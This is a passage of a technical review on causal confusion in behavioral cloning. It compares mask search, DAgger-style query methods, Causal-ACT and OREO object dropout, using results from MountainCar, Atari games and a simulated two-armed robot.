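If nuisance inputs do harm through covariate shift rather than a causal mistake, as Spencer and colleagues argue, the right question is whether the demonstrations cover the states that the learner will reach. They distinguish three regimes:

- **Easy.** The learner's policy class contains the expert's policy. With enough data, plain cloning recovers it.
- **Goldilocks.** The class doesn't contain the expert's policy, but the expert visits every state that the learner visits, and no state is more than C times as common for the learner as for the expert. A simulator and the existing demonstrations are then enough to correct the shift.
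- **Hard.** The class doesn't contain the expert's policy, and the learner reaches states that the expert never visits. The expert then has to answer new questions, as in DAgger.

The correction in the Goldilocks regime gives more weight to states the learner visits more often than the expert does. In the driving example, 10 of the 1,000 recorded frames show a hazard with the light off. When a policy that follows the light drives the car, the light never comes on, so if hazards come up as often as before, such frames make up 20 percent of what it sees. That is 20 times their share of the recordings, so they get a weight of 20. On the reweighted recordings, the policy's error rises from 2 percent to 20 percent, which is easily enough to rule it out without querying the driver.

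Like the earlier reweighting of these frames, this fails if the recordings contain no such cases. Spencer and colleagues prove that their ALICE methods keep the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's proportional to the length of the run, if the weights are accurate and the expert can recover from mistakes. They did not show a practical gain on standard tasks, because plain cloning already left little to improve.

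Their own results also challenge the testbeds. With 25 expert runs per task and seven random seeds, they compared clones with and without the previous action as an input:

| Task | Expert | Clone | Clone with previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,514.6 | 4,388.4 | 4,338.1 |
| Ant | 4,185.9 | 3,352.9 | 2,919.2 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 | 4,451 |

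On MountainCar, the previous action did no harm. Twenty-five runs of about 100 steps give roughly 2,500 examples, compared with 300 by default in the code that de Haan and colleagues released, so a shortage of data is a good explanation for the difference. With the previous action as an input, the Walker2d clone lost about 17 percent of its return and the Ant clone about 13 percent, but returns varied so much between runs that neither loss is certain. Causal confusion seems to depend heavily on the amount of data and on how well the network is trained, but more data and better training don't clearly remove it everywhere.

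If Spencer and colleagues are right, the mask search can still be useful, but for a reason that has less to do with causality. Several policies fit the demonstrations, and the search adds the assumption that the expert uses some fixed subset of the inputs. This leaves a finite list of candidates, so a few answers from the expert can decide between them. Spencer and colleagues grant that the search can need far fewer samples than DAgger, but they object that it still needs an expert to answer questions.

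The three regimes also suggest when the search is worth trying. When ordinary demonstrations are easy to collect and the network can represent the expert, collecting more of them is simpler than searching. A few thousand recorded MountainCar steps may take less effort to collect than answers to 20 interactive questions. When the learner has to recover from situations that the expert never entered, DAgger is the better choice because no mask will supply the missing behavior. The search is most useful between these two cases, when the network already contains a good policy but the demonstrations are too few or too uniform to single it out.

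Spencer and colleagues also argue that researchers should compare imitation methods with carefully tuned versions of cloning and DAgger, rather than with random play and the expert. The margins in the 2019 experiments would probably be smaller against those baselines.

### Newer ways to ask fewer questions

The original DAgger is also no longer the strongest baseline on query counts, because later methods avoid labeling every state. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes ThriftyDAgger, in which a robot asks for help in novel states, where an ensemble of policies disagrees, and in risky states, where it estimates a low chance of completing the task. Thresholds control how often it asks, so the method depends on accurate estimates of novelty and risk. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), the robot likewise requests guidance only when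 needed, partly to reduce the mental load on the person.

*Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) sets a fixed budget of expert queries. Its method chooses the time steps in each episode at which to query the expert, and training stops when either the queries or the environment steps run out. Counting both queries and environment steps would also make comparisons with the mask search fairer.

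*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) presents OVI+, a method that reuses the expert's earlier labels and collects fresh, unlabeled states by running the learner. This lowers the bound on the expert queries needed to reach an error of ε from order ε⁻⁴ to order ε⁻², ignoring logarithmic factors and the complexity of the function class. For ε = 0.1, that is a drop from 10,000 to 100, up to constants. The bound on learner runs stays at order ε⁻⁴.

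These savings probably narrow the mask search's advantage, but they don't directly address the choice of inputs. For example, if every member of ThriftyDAgger's ensemble receives all the inputs and trains on the same recordings, they may all learn to follow the brake light. They would then wrongly agree that the car should keep going when a pedestrian appears and the light is off, so the novelty test would not trigger a question, though the risk estimate might. The masked policies disagree in that state because some of them can't see the light.

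A learner could combine the two approaches by using disagreement between masks to choose its questions, using the answers to select a mask, and then adding the same answers to the training data, as DAgger does. Each label would then help both to identify the inputs and to correct the policy, with no extra work for the expert.

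## Which variables the causal graph is drawn over

A mask can separate causes from nuisance variables only if no input mixes the two. MountainCar and Hopper meet this condition because each input is a single reading, such as a position or a previous action. A camera image isn't divided into such variables, so the learner has to construct them, and the mask search is limited by how well they separate causes from nuisances.

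### Masking pixels

The simplest variables to use are the pixels. A person who covers the dashboard is using a pixel mask, which works because the brake light stays in one place. Finding such a mask by trial is much harder. Suppose the digit showing the previous action in an Atari game covers 20 pixels. A mask that hides each pixel with probability one half hides all 20 about once in a million draws, and the network can usually read the digit from the pixels that remain. Hiding any one pixel therefore barely changes the return, which gives the linear score used in the search almost no signal. The search would also need at least 7,057 episodes for a frame of 84 by 84 pixels.

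Moving objects cause a more basic problem. The expert in Pong responds to the ball's position, but a given pixel shows the ball in one frame and the background in the next. A fixed mask can't follow the ball, so it has to keep every pixel the ball might cross, along with anything else that appears there.

### Inputs that mix a cause with a nuisance

A short list of numbers can have the same defect. Suppose that a cause c and a nuisance input n are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, that their correlation is ρ, and that the expert's action is c. The learner doesn't receive c and n, but only the two mixtures

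u = (c + n)/√2 and v = (c − n)/√2.

This is a rotation by 45 degrees. It loses no information, because c = (u + v)/√2. Yet no mask over u and v isolates the cause:

| Mask (u, v) | Best prediction of the action | In terms of c and n |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | u/√2 | (c + n)/2 |
| (0, 1) | v/√2 | (c − n)/2 |
| (1, 1) | (u + v)/√2 | c |

Keeping only one mixture gives the nuisance input as much influence as the cause. Keeping both allows the correct policy, but the policy then also receives all of n, so the mask has no effect and the policy is an ordinary clone. With limited data, that clone may well go wrong. If ρ = 0.99, the variance in the demonstrations is 1.99 for u and only 0.01 for v, so a network that ignores v fits almost as well as the correct policy.

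Mixing does no such harm when it stays within the causes or within the nuisances. If a rotation mixed MountainCar's position with its velocity and left the previous action alone, the search could keep both mixtures and drop the previous action. A mask can isolate the causes whenever some subset of the inputs contains everything the expert uses and doesn't change when only the nuisances change. This condition is weaker than disentanglement, which requires each coordinate to carry one factor of variation. But disentanglement is the safer target because nobody knows in advance which factors are causes.

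### The β-VAE encoding

For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues obtained their coordinates from a β-VAE, the kind of image encoder that Pfrommer and colleagues also used. For each image x, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every coordinate. A decoder then rebuilds the image from values z drawn at random from these distributions. Training minimizes

reconstruction error + β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ N(0, I)),

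where q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution and N(0, I) is a set of independent standard normal variables. The second term puts a price on the information that the coordinates hold about the image, and a larger β raises the price. In practice this encourages the network to store separate factors in separate coordinates.

This doesn't guarantee that each coordinate captures a separate factor, though. Independent standard normal variables have the same joint distribution after any rotation, so rotated coordinates would match that distribution as well as the originals did, and a flexible decoder could undo the rotation. The encoder's separate noise on each coordinate does favor some directions over others. But the loss doesn't include the expert's actions, so no term in it distinguishes the causes of those actions from nuisance variables.

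De Haan and colleagues trained the encoder on frames from both expert and random play, so that it would also cover states the expert never reached. They used the mean of each coordinate as the policy's input. The encoder and decoder both used CoordConv layers, which add each pixel's position to the input of a convolution, making it easier to represent where an object is. The encoding had 30 coordinates for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown. The researchers chose these numbers by eye, as the smallest that still gave good reconstructions. A referee of the paper remarked that this choice might be hard to make in an arbitrary domain. With too few coordinates, some objects disappear from the encoding, and extra coordinates lengthen the search.

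The policy can't adjust the encoder, and this costs reward. In the earlier run with 30 coordinates for every game, clones trained without the added display scored as follows:

| Input to the clone | Pong | Enduro | UpNDown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 15.0 | 39.5 | 80.9 |
| 30 coordinates | 12.3 | 36.7 | 54.5 |

On UpNDown, the encoding lowered the score by about a third, which may be why the game later got 50 coordinates. Even the mask search scored only 66.3 on this game, well below the clone trained on images. Adopting the method on a new task makes sense only if the search is expected to recover more than the encoding loses.

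### Pong frames with the nuisances resampled

If the encoder can also generate images, one can see what a mask hides. De Haan and colleagues encoded a Pong frame, replaced every coordinate that the search had labeled a nuisance with a random draw from the standard normal distribution, and decoded the result, repeating this several times. The ball and paddles stayed the same across the generated frames, while the digit for the previous action changed or became unreadable.

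As a control, they did the same with a random mask that hid the same number of coordinates, and the ball and paddles changed a great deal. So the result depends on which coordinates are resampled, not just how many. The search had picked out the coordinates that carried the digit rather than those that carried the game.

This is the best direct evidence that the method found causes in an image-based task. It is more convincing than a high score, since a mask can improve play for other reasons. However, it covers only one game, in which the objects are few and simple. An unreadable digit is also ambiguous, because the random draws may have produced an odd combination of values, or the kept coordinates may still hold part of the old digit. One could check by drawing random digits on the frames and training a classifier to read them from the kept coordinates alone. If the classifier did no better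 than chance, the separation would be complete.

### Rotating MountainCar's inputs

The referee had also called disentanglement a strong assumption and asked what would happen if it failed. De Haan and colleagues tested this on the confounded MountainCar task by applying one fixed, random rotation to the list of position, velocity and previous action. They trained the graph-parameterized policy on the rotated list and ran both searches:

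| Search | Separate inputs | Rotated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 episodes, scored by return | −137 | −145 |
| 20 expert queries | −140 | −165 |

At one point per step, the rotation worsened the result by 8 steps in one search and 25 in the other. The rotated inputs contain the same information as before, but a random rotation almost certainly puts some of the previous action into all three coordinates, so no mask can hide the previous action without hiding anything else.

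De Haan and colleagues describe the drop as significant but report no spread for these figures, so the 8-step difference could be partly noise. The 25-step difference is harder to dismiss as noise. The return-based search may drop less because it selects for the same quantity that the final test measures. It can therefore settle on a mask that happens to weaken the influence of the previous action, even though no mask removes it. A search based on expert answers lacks this advantage. The test supports the assumption, but it involves only three inputs and a linear mixture, so it doesn't show how badly a real image encoder could violate that assumption.

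### An attempt to reproduce the Atari results

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* reimplements the 2019 method, CCIL, for Atari because the released code covers only MountainCar. At first, a policy trained on the fixed β-VAE coordinates predicted the expert's actions no better than chance. The policy beat chance only when the encoder was also trained to predict those actions.

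Their explanation is that reconstruction alone may not preserve the information the policy needs. This is plausible in a game like Pong, where the ball covers only a few pixels. An encoder can leave out the ball with almost no reconstruction error, but the policy can't play without it.

The repair may have created another problem. In the confounded games, the digit for the previous action strongly predicts the next action, so training the encoder to predict actions encourages it to store the digit. The encoder might do this most easily by storing the expected action in one coordinate, computed from both the ball and the digit. That coordinate would mix a cause with a nuisance, and a mask couldn't separate the two. The paper doesn't report whether this happened, but it's a risk for any encoder trained on the same correlations that mislead the clone.

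Without any search, CCIL scored below ordinary behavioral cloning in 22 of 27 confounded games. Its mean human-normalized score was 71.7 percent, against 73.2 percent for cloning, and its median was 36.2 percent, against 44.1 percent. The result is more informative in the ordinary version of Pong, where CCIL scored −19.8, close to the minimum of −21, and cloning scored 3.7. That version has no added display to mislead the policy, so the encoding is the most likely cause of CCIL's low score.

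The researchers then ran the return-based search for 100 episodes in each of six confounded games, and scores improved only slightly. This looks like a contradiction of the 2019 results, in which the search fully made up for the added display in Pong and UpNDown. But the two experiments differ in many ways:

| | De Haan and colleagues | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Games with a search | 3 | 6 |
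| Image input | two consecutive frames | one grayscale frame, 84 by 84 pixels |
| Demonstrations | a fully trained expert | last episodes of a learning agent's training run |
| Encoder's training goal | reconstruction | reconstruction and action prediction |
| Length of search | up to 2,000 episodes | 100 episodes |
| Compared with | a clone using the same encoding | a clone trained on images |

The length of the search matters most for the claim about interaction. The example commands in the code release, *OREO* (2021), use an encoding with 50 coordinates and β = 4. For 50 coordinates, 100 episodes is only about twice the minimum needed to fit the weights, and the standard error of each weight is still at least a fifth of the scatter in returns. After 2,000 episodes, it is under a twentieth of the scatter. The same commands appear to train the encoder on 20 demonstration episodes and no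 random play, so the encoder may also have poorly encoded the screens that half-working policies reach.

The input also matters, since a single frame of Pong doesn't show which way the ball is moving. A clone trained on images is harder to beat than one that uses the same encoding as the method being tested.

The reproduction doesn't refute the original results, but it shows that the encoder is the fragile part of the method. Experienced researchers followed the published procedure, and the encoder's predictions were no better than chance. They were building a baseline for their own method, so they had less reason to keep tuning the encoder, but most people who tried the original method would be in a similar position.

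### Masks over 153,600 image features

*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, by Yifei Chen and colleagues (July 2025), claims that disentanglement is unnecessary. Its method, Causal-ACT, adds a mask search to the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), a robot policy that predicts the next 100 actions at once from a camera image and the positions of the robot's joints.

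The image encoder is ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, and unlike the β-VAE, it trains together with the policy. Its output has 512 channels at each point of a 15-by-20 grid, or 153,600 features, and the mask has one entry per feature. Training again uses uniformly random masks, which leave the joint positions visible.

The task uses a simulation of ALOHA, a two-armed robot. The right arm has to pick up a red cube and pass it to the left arm. The cube starts at a random place in a 20-by-20-centimeter area. The demonstrations, each 8 seconds long, came from a script with access to the simulator's exact state. During training, six other cubes lay on the table, always in the same colors and positions. The researchers removed them for the test.

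They also compared Causal-ACT with domain randomization, which means training ACT on demonstrations with varied surroundings, in this case one to six extra cubes of varying colors and positions. The success rates below come from the test without extra cubes, with three trained policies per row and 50 episodes per policy.

| Policy | Touched | Lifted | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
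| ACT, randomized, always six extra cubes | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| ACT, randomized, six cubes in 69% of cases | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| ACT, randomized, six cubes in 49% of cases | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| ACT, randomized, one to six equally often | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Causal-ACT, selected mask | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Causal-ACT, random mask | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Causal-ACT, no mask | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

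The paper's text gives Causal-ACT's transfer rate as 0.88, but its tables list 0.88 as the rate for touching the cube. With the extra cubes present, the transfer rate was 0.89 for ACT and 0.96 for Causal-ACT.

The improvement from 0.23 to 0.82 is large, and it took no new demonstrations. The best version of domain randomization did even better, but someone had to know which part of the scene might change and collect demonstrations that varied it.

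Training with half the features hidden accounts for 25 of the 59 percentage points gained, and the choice of mask accounts for the other 34. With a random mask, transfers rise to 0.48, and the policy lifts the cube about as often as it does with the selected mask.

We can learn little about causal confusion from the result with no mask. The policy rarely touched the cube, which looks more like a general breakdown than a dependence on the surroundings. Nearly every training mask kept between 76,000 and 77,600 features, so the network had never received anything close to all 153,600 at once. Chen and colleagues mention this lack of training as one likely cause of the failure, along with the amount of irrelevant data.

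The experiment also probably doesn't test causal confusion in the sense used so far, because the extra cubes never changed during training and a constant can't be correlated with the expert's actions. ACT may have failed because removing the cubes changed its image features in ways that did not occur in training. That weakness is common, but it differs from relying on a variable that is correlated with the expert's actions, such as a brake light.

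### What unique solvability proves

Chen and colleagues' theoretical argument depends on unique solvability. A functional causal model is uniquely solvable with respect to a variable if, for any fixed values of all the other variables and the noise, exactly one value satisfies the variable's equation. This can fail when a variable appears on both sides of its own equation. For example, x = x has infinitely many solutions and x = x + 1 has none.

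The proof uses an existing lemma that a model is uniquely solvable with respect to a single variable exactly when that variable has no arrow to itself. In imitation learning, the arrows into the action come only from the current observations, so the action has no arrow to itself and the model is uniquely solvable with respect to it. This is true even if the observations influence one another, including in cycles.

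The proof is correct, but it doesn't establish that a mask can separate causes from nuisances. In the two-mixture example, the action is A = (u + v)/√2, which has one solution for every u and v, so the model is uniquely solvable. But this equation makes both mixtures causes of the action, and the mask that keeps them both lets the nuisance input through. The model for the rotated MountainCar task is also uniquely solvable, yet the search still did worse there, and the proposition would hold equally for raw pixels.

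Unique solvability means that a known equation gives one action for each set of inputs. It does not show that demonstrations determine the equation, since they usually fit many equations.

The disagreement is partly over the word "disentangled". Chen and colleagues take it to mean that the inputs are statistically independent once the previous action is known. They are right that a mask search doesn't need this, since the search worked in MountainCar, where position and velocity are not independent in that way. But the search does need each input not to combine a cause with a nuisance, and the proposition doesn't address this.

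ResNet features probably violate it. Each point on the final grid can respond to a window of more than 400 pixels in a 480-by-640 image, so one feature may respond to both the red cube and its neighbors. Random masks during training make this worse by encouraging the network to store the same information in many features. That information then survives almost any mask, like a digit spread over 20 pixels.

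### Fifty episodes for 153,600 weights

The search in Causal-ACT ran for 50 episodes, and their returns leave the weights almost entirely undetermined. Determining all the weights would take at least 153,601 episodes, or about two weeks of continuous 8-second runs.

Such a search could help even if it estimates each feature's weight poorly. In a favorable case, the linear score is exactly right, returns have no noise, and the true weights follow a normal distribution. If the regression also chooses the smallest weights that fit the data, as standard software does, the estimated weight has the correct sign for about 50.6 percent of the features. This is barely better than a coin flip, but the slight advantage adds up over 153,600 features, so the selected mask would score between five and six standard deviations above the average random mask.

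Noise would reduce that figure considerably, but the figure still makes the rise from 0.48 to 0.82 believable. It also means that nearly half the features would be wrongly kept or wrongly masked out. The search can therefore find a much better policy without identifying which features are causes. Chen and colleagues name the size of the search space as a limitation and more efficient mask sampling as future work.

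How impressive the result is depends on whether the extra cubes were present during those 50 episodes, which the paper doesn't specify. If they were absent, the search selected the mask under the test conditions. ACT had no such opportunity, and a fair comparison would also give it 50 test episodes, for instance to choose among several trained versions. If the cubes were present, it is harder to see what the search could learn about them, because they never moved and hiding them would not increase the return. A mask that made the policy more reliable in general might still help after the cubes were removed, so we can't tell from the high success rate whether they were present during the search.

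Using fewer variables would make the weights possible to estimate. A mask with one entry for each of the 512 channels would need 513 episodes, and one with an entry for each of the 300 grid points would need 301. But a channel or grid point may not correspond to an object, and each grid point's window is wide enough that it would still mix neighboring cubes. Grouping features by object would fit the condition better, if the learner can find the objects without being told what they are.

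## Dropping whole objects during training

Objects already in an ordinary game can mislead a clone. In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, Jongjin Park, Younggyo Seo and colleagues trained some clones on normal frames of Pong and others on frames with the scoreboard covered. They tested both kinds with the scoreboard visible and with it covered. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, and each figure is an average over four training runs.

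| Trained on | Scoreboard visible | Scoreboard covered |
|---|---|---|
| Normal frames | 3.1 | −15.6 |
| Frames with the scoreboard covered | 15.9 | 16.6 |

The drop to −15.6 could partly reflect an unfamiliar image, since those clones had never seen a frame without a scoreboard, though the clones trained without one lost less than a point when it was shown. The first group's score of only 3.1 on normal frames, which they were trained on, is more telling. Removing the scoreboard during training improved play by more than 12 points, and masking the dashboard likewise improved driving in the driving example.

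It is less obvious why the score would predict the expert's next move. One possibility is that a score such as 12 to 5 occurs in only a few short stretches of the recordings, so a network can use it to recall what the expert did there.

Covering the scoreboard worked because a person knew what to cover. Park and colleagues designed OREO (object-aware regularization) for cases where nobody knows which object might mislead the policy. It hides objects at random during training so that the policy can't depend on any one of them. It needs only the demonstrations, with no expert queries, rewards or trial runs.

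### Finding objects without labels

OREO begins by training a vector-quantized variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), the same kind of encoder as in the CRLR test, on the demonstration frames. This network keeps the spatial layout of the image and describes each region with an entry from a fixed list. The encoder turns a frame of 84 by 84 pixels into a grid of roughly 10 by 10 positions, with a vector hᵢ at each position i. The list, or codebook, contains K = 512 learned vectors e₁, …, e_K. Each position gets the number of the nearest one, which is its code:

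q(i) = argminₖ ‖hᵢ − eₖ‖.

The decoder has to rebuild the frame from the chosen codebook vectors alone. If s is the frame, h the grid of encoder vectors, e the grid of chosen codebook vectors and d the decoder, training minimizes the sum of three terms:

- ‖s − d(e)‖², the error in the rebuilt frame;
- ‖sg[h] − e‖², which moves the codebook vectors towards the encoder's vectors;
- 0.25 · ‖sg[e] − h‖², which keeps the encoder's vectors close to the codebook.

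The stop-gradient operator, sg, treats its argument as a constant, so the second term adjusts only the codebook and the third adjusts only the encoder.

This training uses no object labels, but regions that look alike tend to get the same or similar codes because the decoder can rebuild them from nearly the same vector. When the researchers colored the codes by similarity, the paddles in Pong and the carrots in Gopher stood out as groups.

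A code therefore represents a kind of appearance rather than an individual object. The two paddles in Pong may share one code, while a large or varied object may span several.

### Dropping a code

The policy trains next. Its image encoder f starts with the weights of the VQ-VAE encoder and then continues to learn. For each frame, OREO draws one keep-or-drop variable mₖ for every code, which is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Each position in the grid takes the value drawn for its code,

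Mᵢ = m_q(i),

and the policy π minimizes

−log π(a | f(s) ⊙ M / (1 − p)),

where a is the expert's action. The mask hides all the features at a position together. Dividing by 1 − p is the usual rescaling for dropout. The experiments used p = 0.5, so the remaining features double.

Suppose that a small Pong frame has a grid of 3 by 4 positions, with code 1 for the background, 2 for the paddles, 3 for the ball and 4 for the scoreboard digits. If the draw is m = (1, 1, 1, 0), the codes and the resulting multipliers are:

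| Codes | Multipliers |
|---|---|
| 4 1 1 4 | 0 2 2 0 |
| 2 1 3 2 | 2 2 2 2 |
| 2 1 1 2 | 2 2 2 2 |

Both digits disappear at once, so the policy has to predict the expert's move from the ball and the paddles. The draw (1, 1, 0, 1) hides the ball and leaves the score visible. OREO makes both draws equally often because it has no information about which object the expert used.

Park and colleagues used five random masks per frame, which helped slightly. They computed the codes once, before training the policy. The finished policy doesn't use the masks or the VQ-VAE, so running it takes no more compute than running an ordinary cloned policy with the same encoder.

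### Why hiding single units is not enough

Ordinary dropout hides each number in the feature map independently. If two scoreboard positions have 256 features each, dropout at a rate of 0.5 hides all 512 with probability 2⁻⁵¹². In a typical training example, about 256 remain, and the network can learn to read the score from those. The policy can therefore keep relying on the score throughout training, whereas OREO hides both positions half the time if they share a code.

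DropBlock, another variant of dropout, hides square blocks of neighboring positions. In these experiments the blocks were 3 by 3, and the drop rate rose gradually to 0.3. A block can cover a small object completely, but a scoreboard with a digit on each side of the screen disappears only when separate blocks happen to cover both digits.

OREO's masking can also leave information about a dropped object in the features. The layer sizes imply that each position in its feature map can respond to a window of up to 70 by 70 pixels, which is most of the frame. A position that the VQ-VAE codes as background can therefore carry information about a nearby digit. Training even encourages the encoder f to store useful information this way, because a copy under a different code often remains after masking. If an object is spread over five codes, only one mask draw in 32 hides all of it.

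### Results with the previous action on the screen

The main test covered 27 Atari games with the previous action drawn on the image. The demonstrations came from a DQN agent, a program that learns to play by reinforcement learning. They were the last 20 or 50 episodes of its training, depending on the game, and contained about 24,000 to 170,000 frames per game. Each policy received one frame at a time and trained for 1,000 passes over the data. The researchers scored each policy over 100 episodes and averaged the results of eight training runs.

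Besides dropout and DropBlock, they compared OREO with two methods that alter the image itself. Cutout hides a random square patch, and RandomShift moves the whole image by up to four pixels. The table gives human-normalized scores in percent.

| Training method | Median | Mean | Mean without Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 44.1 | 73.2 | 58.9 |
| Dropout | 47.4 | 79.0 | 63.5 |
| DropBlock | 49.8 | 91.7 | 65.8 |
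| Cutout | 42.0 | 69.5 | 53.5 |
| RandomShift | 47.6 | 88.1 | 56.5 |
| OREO | 51.2 | 105.6 | 76.4 |

The last column gives the means recalculated without Boxing, because the human reference score for that game is so low. The paper uses a scale from earlier work on DQN, in which the human tester won at Boxing by only 4.3 points. On that scale, cloning's 18.8-point win counts as about 445 percent and OREO's 36.4-point win as about 864 percent. Boxing accounts for nearly half of the 32-point difference between their means. Without it, RandomShift falls below plain cloning. OREO still ranks first, and its lead over DropBlock shrinks only from 13.9 to 10.6 points.

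OREO also scored higher than cloning in 25 of the 27 games and higher than DropBlock in 21. Some of its gains over cloning were large, with the score rising from 241.4 to 522.8 in Enduro and from 3.2 to 14.2 in Pong. The rise in the median, from 44.1 to 51.2 percent, better reflects the gain in a typical game.

Cloning did better than OREO in Asterix (292.2 to 180.8) and Breakout (5.7 to 4.2). In ten other games, OREO beat cloning but another method scored highest. For example, RandomShift scored 1,016.8 in Seaquest and 3,969.2 in PrivateEye, compared with 753.1 and 3,124.9 for OREO. No method was best in every game, and someone with only demonstrations would have no reliable way to tell which to use.

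### The cost of the added display remains

Park and colleagues repeated the comparison on the original games, without the previous action on the screen:

| Mean human-normalized score (%) | Original | Confounded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 82.0 | 73.2 | 8.8 |
| Dropout | 91.5 | 79.0 | 12.5 |
| DropBlock | 99.0 | 91.7 | 7.3 |
| OREO | 114.9 | 105.6 | 9.3 |

The added digit lowers OREO's score by about as many points as it lowers cloning's. Without Boxing, both drops are about 6.4 points, so the match doesn't depend on that game. OREO loses a slightly smaller share of its original score, 8 percent compared with 11 percent for cloning. But OREO raises scores by about 32 points whether or not the digit is there. If it worked mainly by stopping the policy from following the digit, its scores with and without the digit should have been much closer together.

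One would expect this from the earlier dropout calculation, with objects in place of single inputs. Randomly hiding objects during training spreads the policy's weight over everything that predicts the action, and the digit is visible again when the policy plays. OREO can make the policy learn about the ball as well as the digit, but its loss does not favor the ball over the digit.

The researchers attribute the 32 points to nuisance inputs that ordinary games already contain, and the Pong results support them. Pong's scoreboard lowered the clones' score by more than 12 points, while the added digit lowered it by only half a point, from 3.7 to 3.2. Yet hiding whole objects may not be essential for avoiding that loss, because plain dropout achieved most of the improvement in the original Pong. It scored 10.0, compared with 11.6 for DropBlock and 12.5 for OREO.

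Another explanation is that hiding parts of the image reduces overfitting in general, which helps because the demonstrations are limited. The policy has to learn several ways to predict each action, and some of them will still work in states that the demonstrations don't cover. This would help by a similar amount in both conditions, and it doesn't require the policy to stop using any particular object.

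The paper's attention maps, which show where the encoder's activations are largest, fit either explanation. In Enduro, a clone's activations were concentrated on a small area around its own car and on the scoreboard, while OREO's also covered the approaching cars. Park and colleagues say the clone's focus collapses onto a small region, usually the most noticeable effect of the action. The maps suggest that OREO policies represent more of the causes, but a region can be active without changing the action.

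A more direct test would change only the digit in a frame and measure how much the policy's action probabilities shift. Repeating the opening scoreboard experiment with OREO instead of cloning would also help, because a policy that had stopped using the score would do about equally well with the scoreboard covered or visible.

The comparison between conditions also has a weakness, because the display did not reliably hurt cloning in these games. Eight of the 27 clones scored higher with it than without, including the one for KungFuMaster (15,074.8 with the display and 12,900.6 without), but in the rerun by Banayeeanzade and colleagues the display lowered the score in all 15 games. The 9-point average drop therefore mixes real losses with noise, and small differences between methods are weak evidence that one method is better.

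In the original version of DemonAttack, OREO scored 0.0 in all eight runs, while cloning scored 238.8. With the previous action shown on the screen, OREO scored 224.5. A score of zero across 800 episodes suggests that the policies settled on an action that never hits anything, but the cause is unclear.

### Which parts of the method matter

To limit computation, the researchers ran most of their further tests on only eight of the confounded games, chosen at random. Boxing, which inflates the overall mean, was not among them, but the gain was still large. OREO had a mean of 100.1 percent on these games, and cloning had 70.8 percent.

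Park and colleagues tested whether the VQ-VAE alone explains the gain. Policies trained on its fixed features averaged 41.3 percent with plain cloning, 45.7 percent with dropout and 53.0 percent with DropBlock, all worse than ordinary clones. In Enduro, the fixed-feature policy with dropout scored 57.1, about a ninth of OREO's score. Park and colleagues blame reconstruction training, as they did for their CCIL encoder, which is why OREO's encoder continues to be trained.

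This shows that the VQ-VAE features alone don't explain the result, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of hiding objects, because OREO both masks by code and trains its encoder further. A cleaner control would start an encoder from the VQ-VAE weights, keep training it, and apply ordinary dropout or DropBlock. If that came close to 100 percent, the starting weights would explain most of the improvement.

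Scores rose as the drop rate p increased from 0.25 to 0.5 to 0.75. The main results used 0.5, so a higher rate might have improved them. DropBlock ran at its own default rate of 0.3, so weaker masking could explain part of its lower scores.

A codebook size of 128 worked better than 64 or 512, the other sizes tested. This may be because a small codebook gives different objects the same code, while a large one splits an object into parts that are dropped separately. The main results used 512, so there is some room to improve them.

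**Number of demonstrations.** With 5 to 50 demonstrations, OREO always improved on cloning. It also beat dropout and DropBlock, except with five, where the researchers suspect VQ-VAE training becomes unstable.

When the input is four consecutive frames, OREO drops each chosen code from all four. It averaged 87.4 percent on the eight games, compared with 71.0 for dropout, 68.8 for DropBlock and 62.3 for cloning. Both OREO and cloning scored lower than they had with a single frame, even though four frames contain more information. This is consistent with the copycat problem that observation histories can cause.

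The drop rate and codebook size are also hard to choose, because held-out accuracy is a poor guide. When Park and colleagues tracked a clone's accuracy on five held-out games of confounded Pong, it did not rise and fall with the score. Finding better settings therefore requires running policies in the game, which OREO is supposed to make unnecessary. The researchers avoided such tuning by using the same default settings in every game, so their main results are a fair estimate of what a user could get without it.

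They also compared OREO with DropBottleneck, a method that learns to drop features that are redundant for predicting a chosen target, in this case the expert's action. DropBottleneck scored lower than OREO in confounded Pong (8.2 against 14.2) but higher in CrazyClimber (60,996.8 against 55,523.4). The researchers point out that a nuisance input looks relevant under this approach because it does help to predict the expert's action.

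On a data set of 50,000 frames, OREO took 6 hours to train on one graphics processor, and behavioral cloning took 3. The VQ-VAE accounts for the extra time. This is a small drawback, since OREO needs nothing more from the expert and doesn't run a partly trained policy.

### Compared with methods that practice in the game

The strongest claim for OREO is that it can beat two methods that learn by playing as well as from demonstrations, GAIL and disagreement-regularized imitation learning (DRIL). DRIL trains several clones on the same demonstrations, then improves a policy by reinforcement learning, penalizing it for reaching states where the clones disagree. Disagreement is a sign that the demonstrations don't cover those states.

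GAIL and DRIL each practiced for 20 million steps in every one of six confounded games, but OREO scored higher than both in most of them without any practice. The comparison with GAIL means little because GAIL scored close to zero in most of the games, and de Haan and colleagues had also found that it failed on Atari. DRIL is the more serious competitor. Park and colleagues accept that methods that practice in the game might overtake OREO if they had more practice.

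The researchers also trained DRIL's clones with OREO, and DRIL then needed fewer steps to improve in CrazyClimber and Pong, the two games they tried. This is plausible because clones that all follow the same misleading digit will agree, so DRIL does not penalize the mistake.

### Limits and later object-based methods

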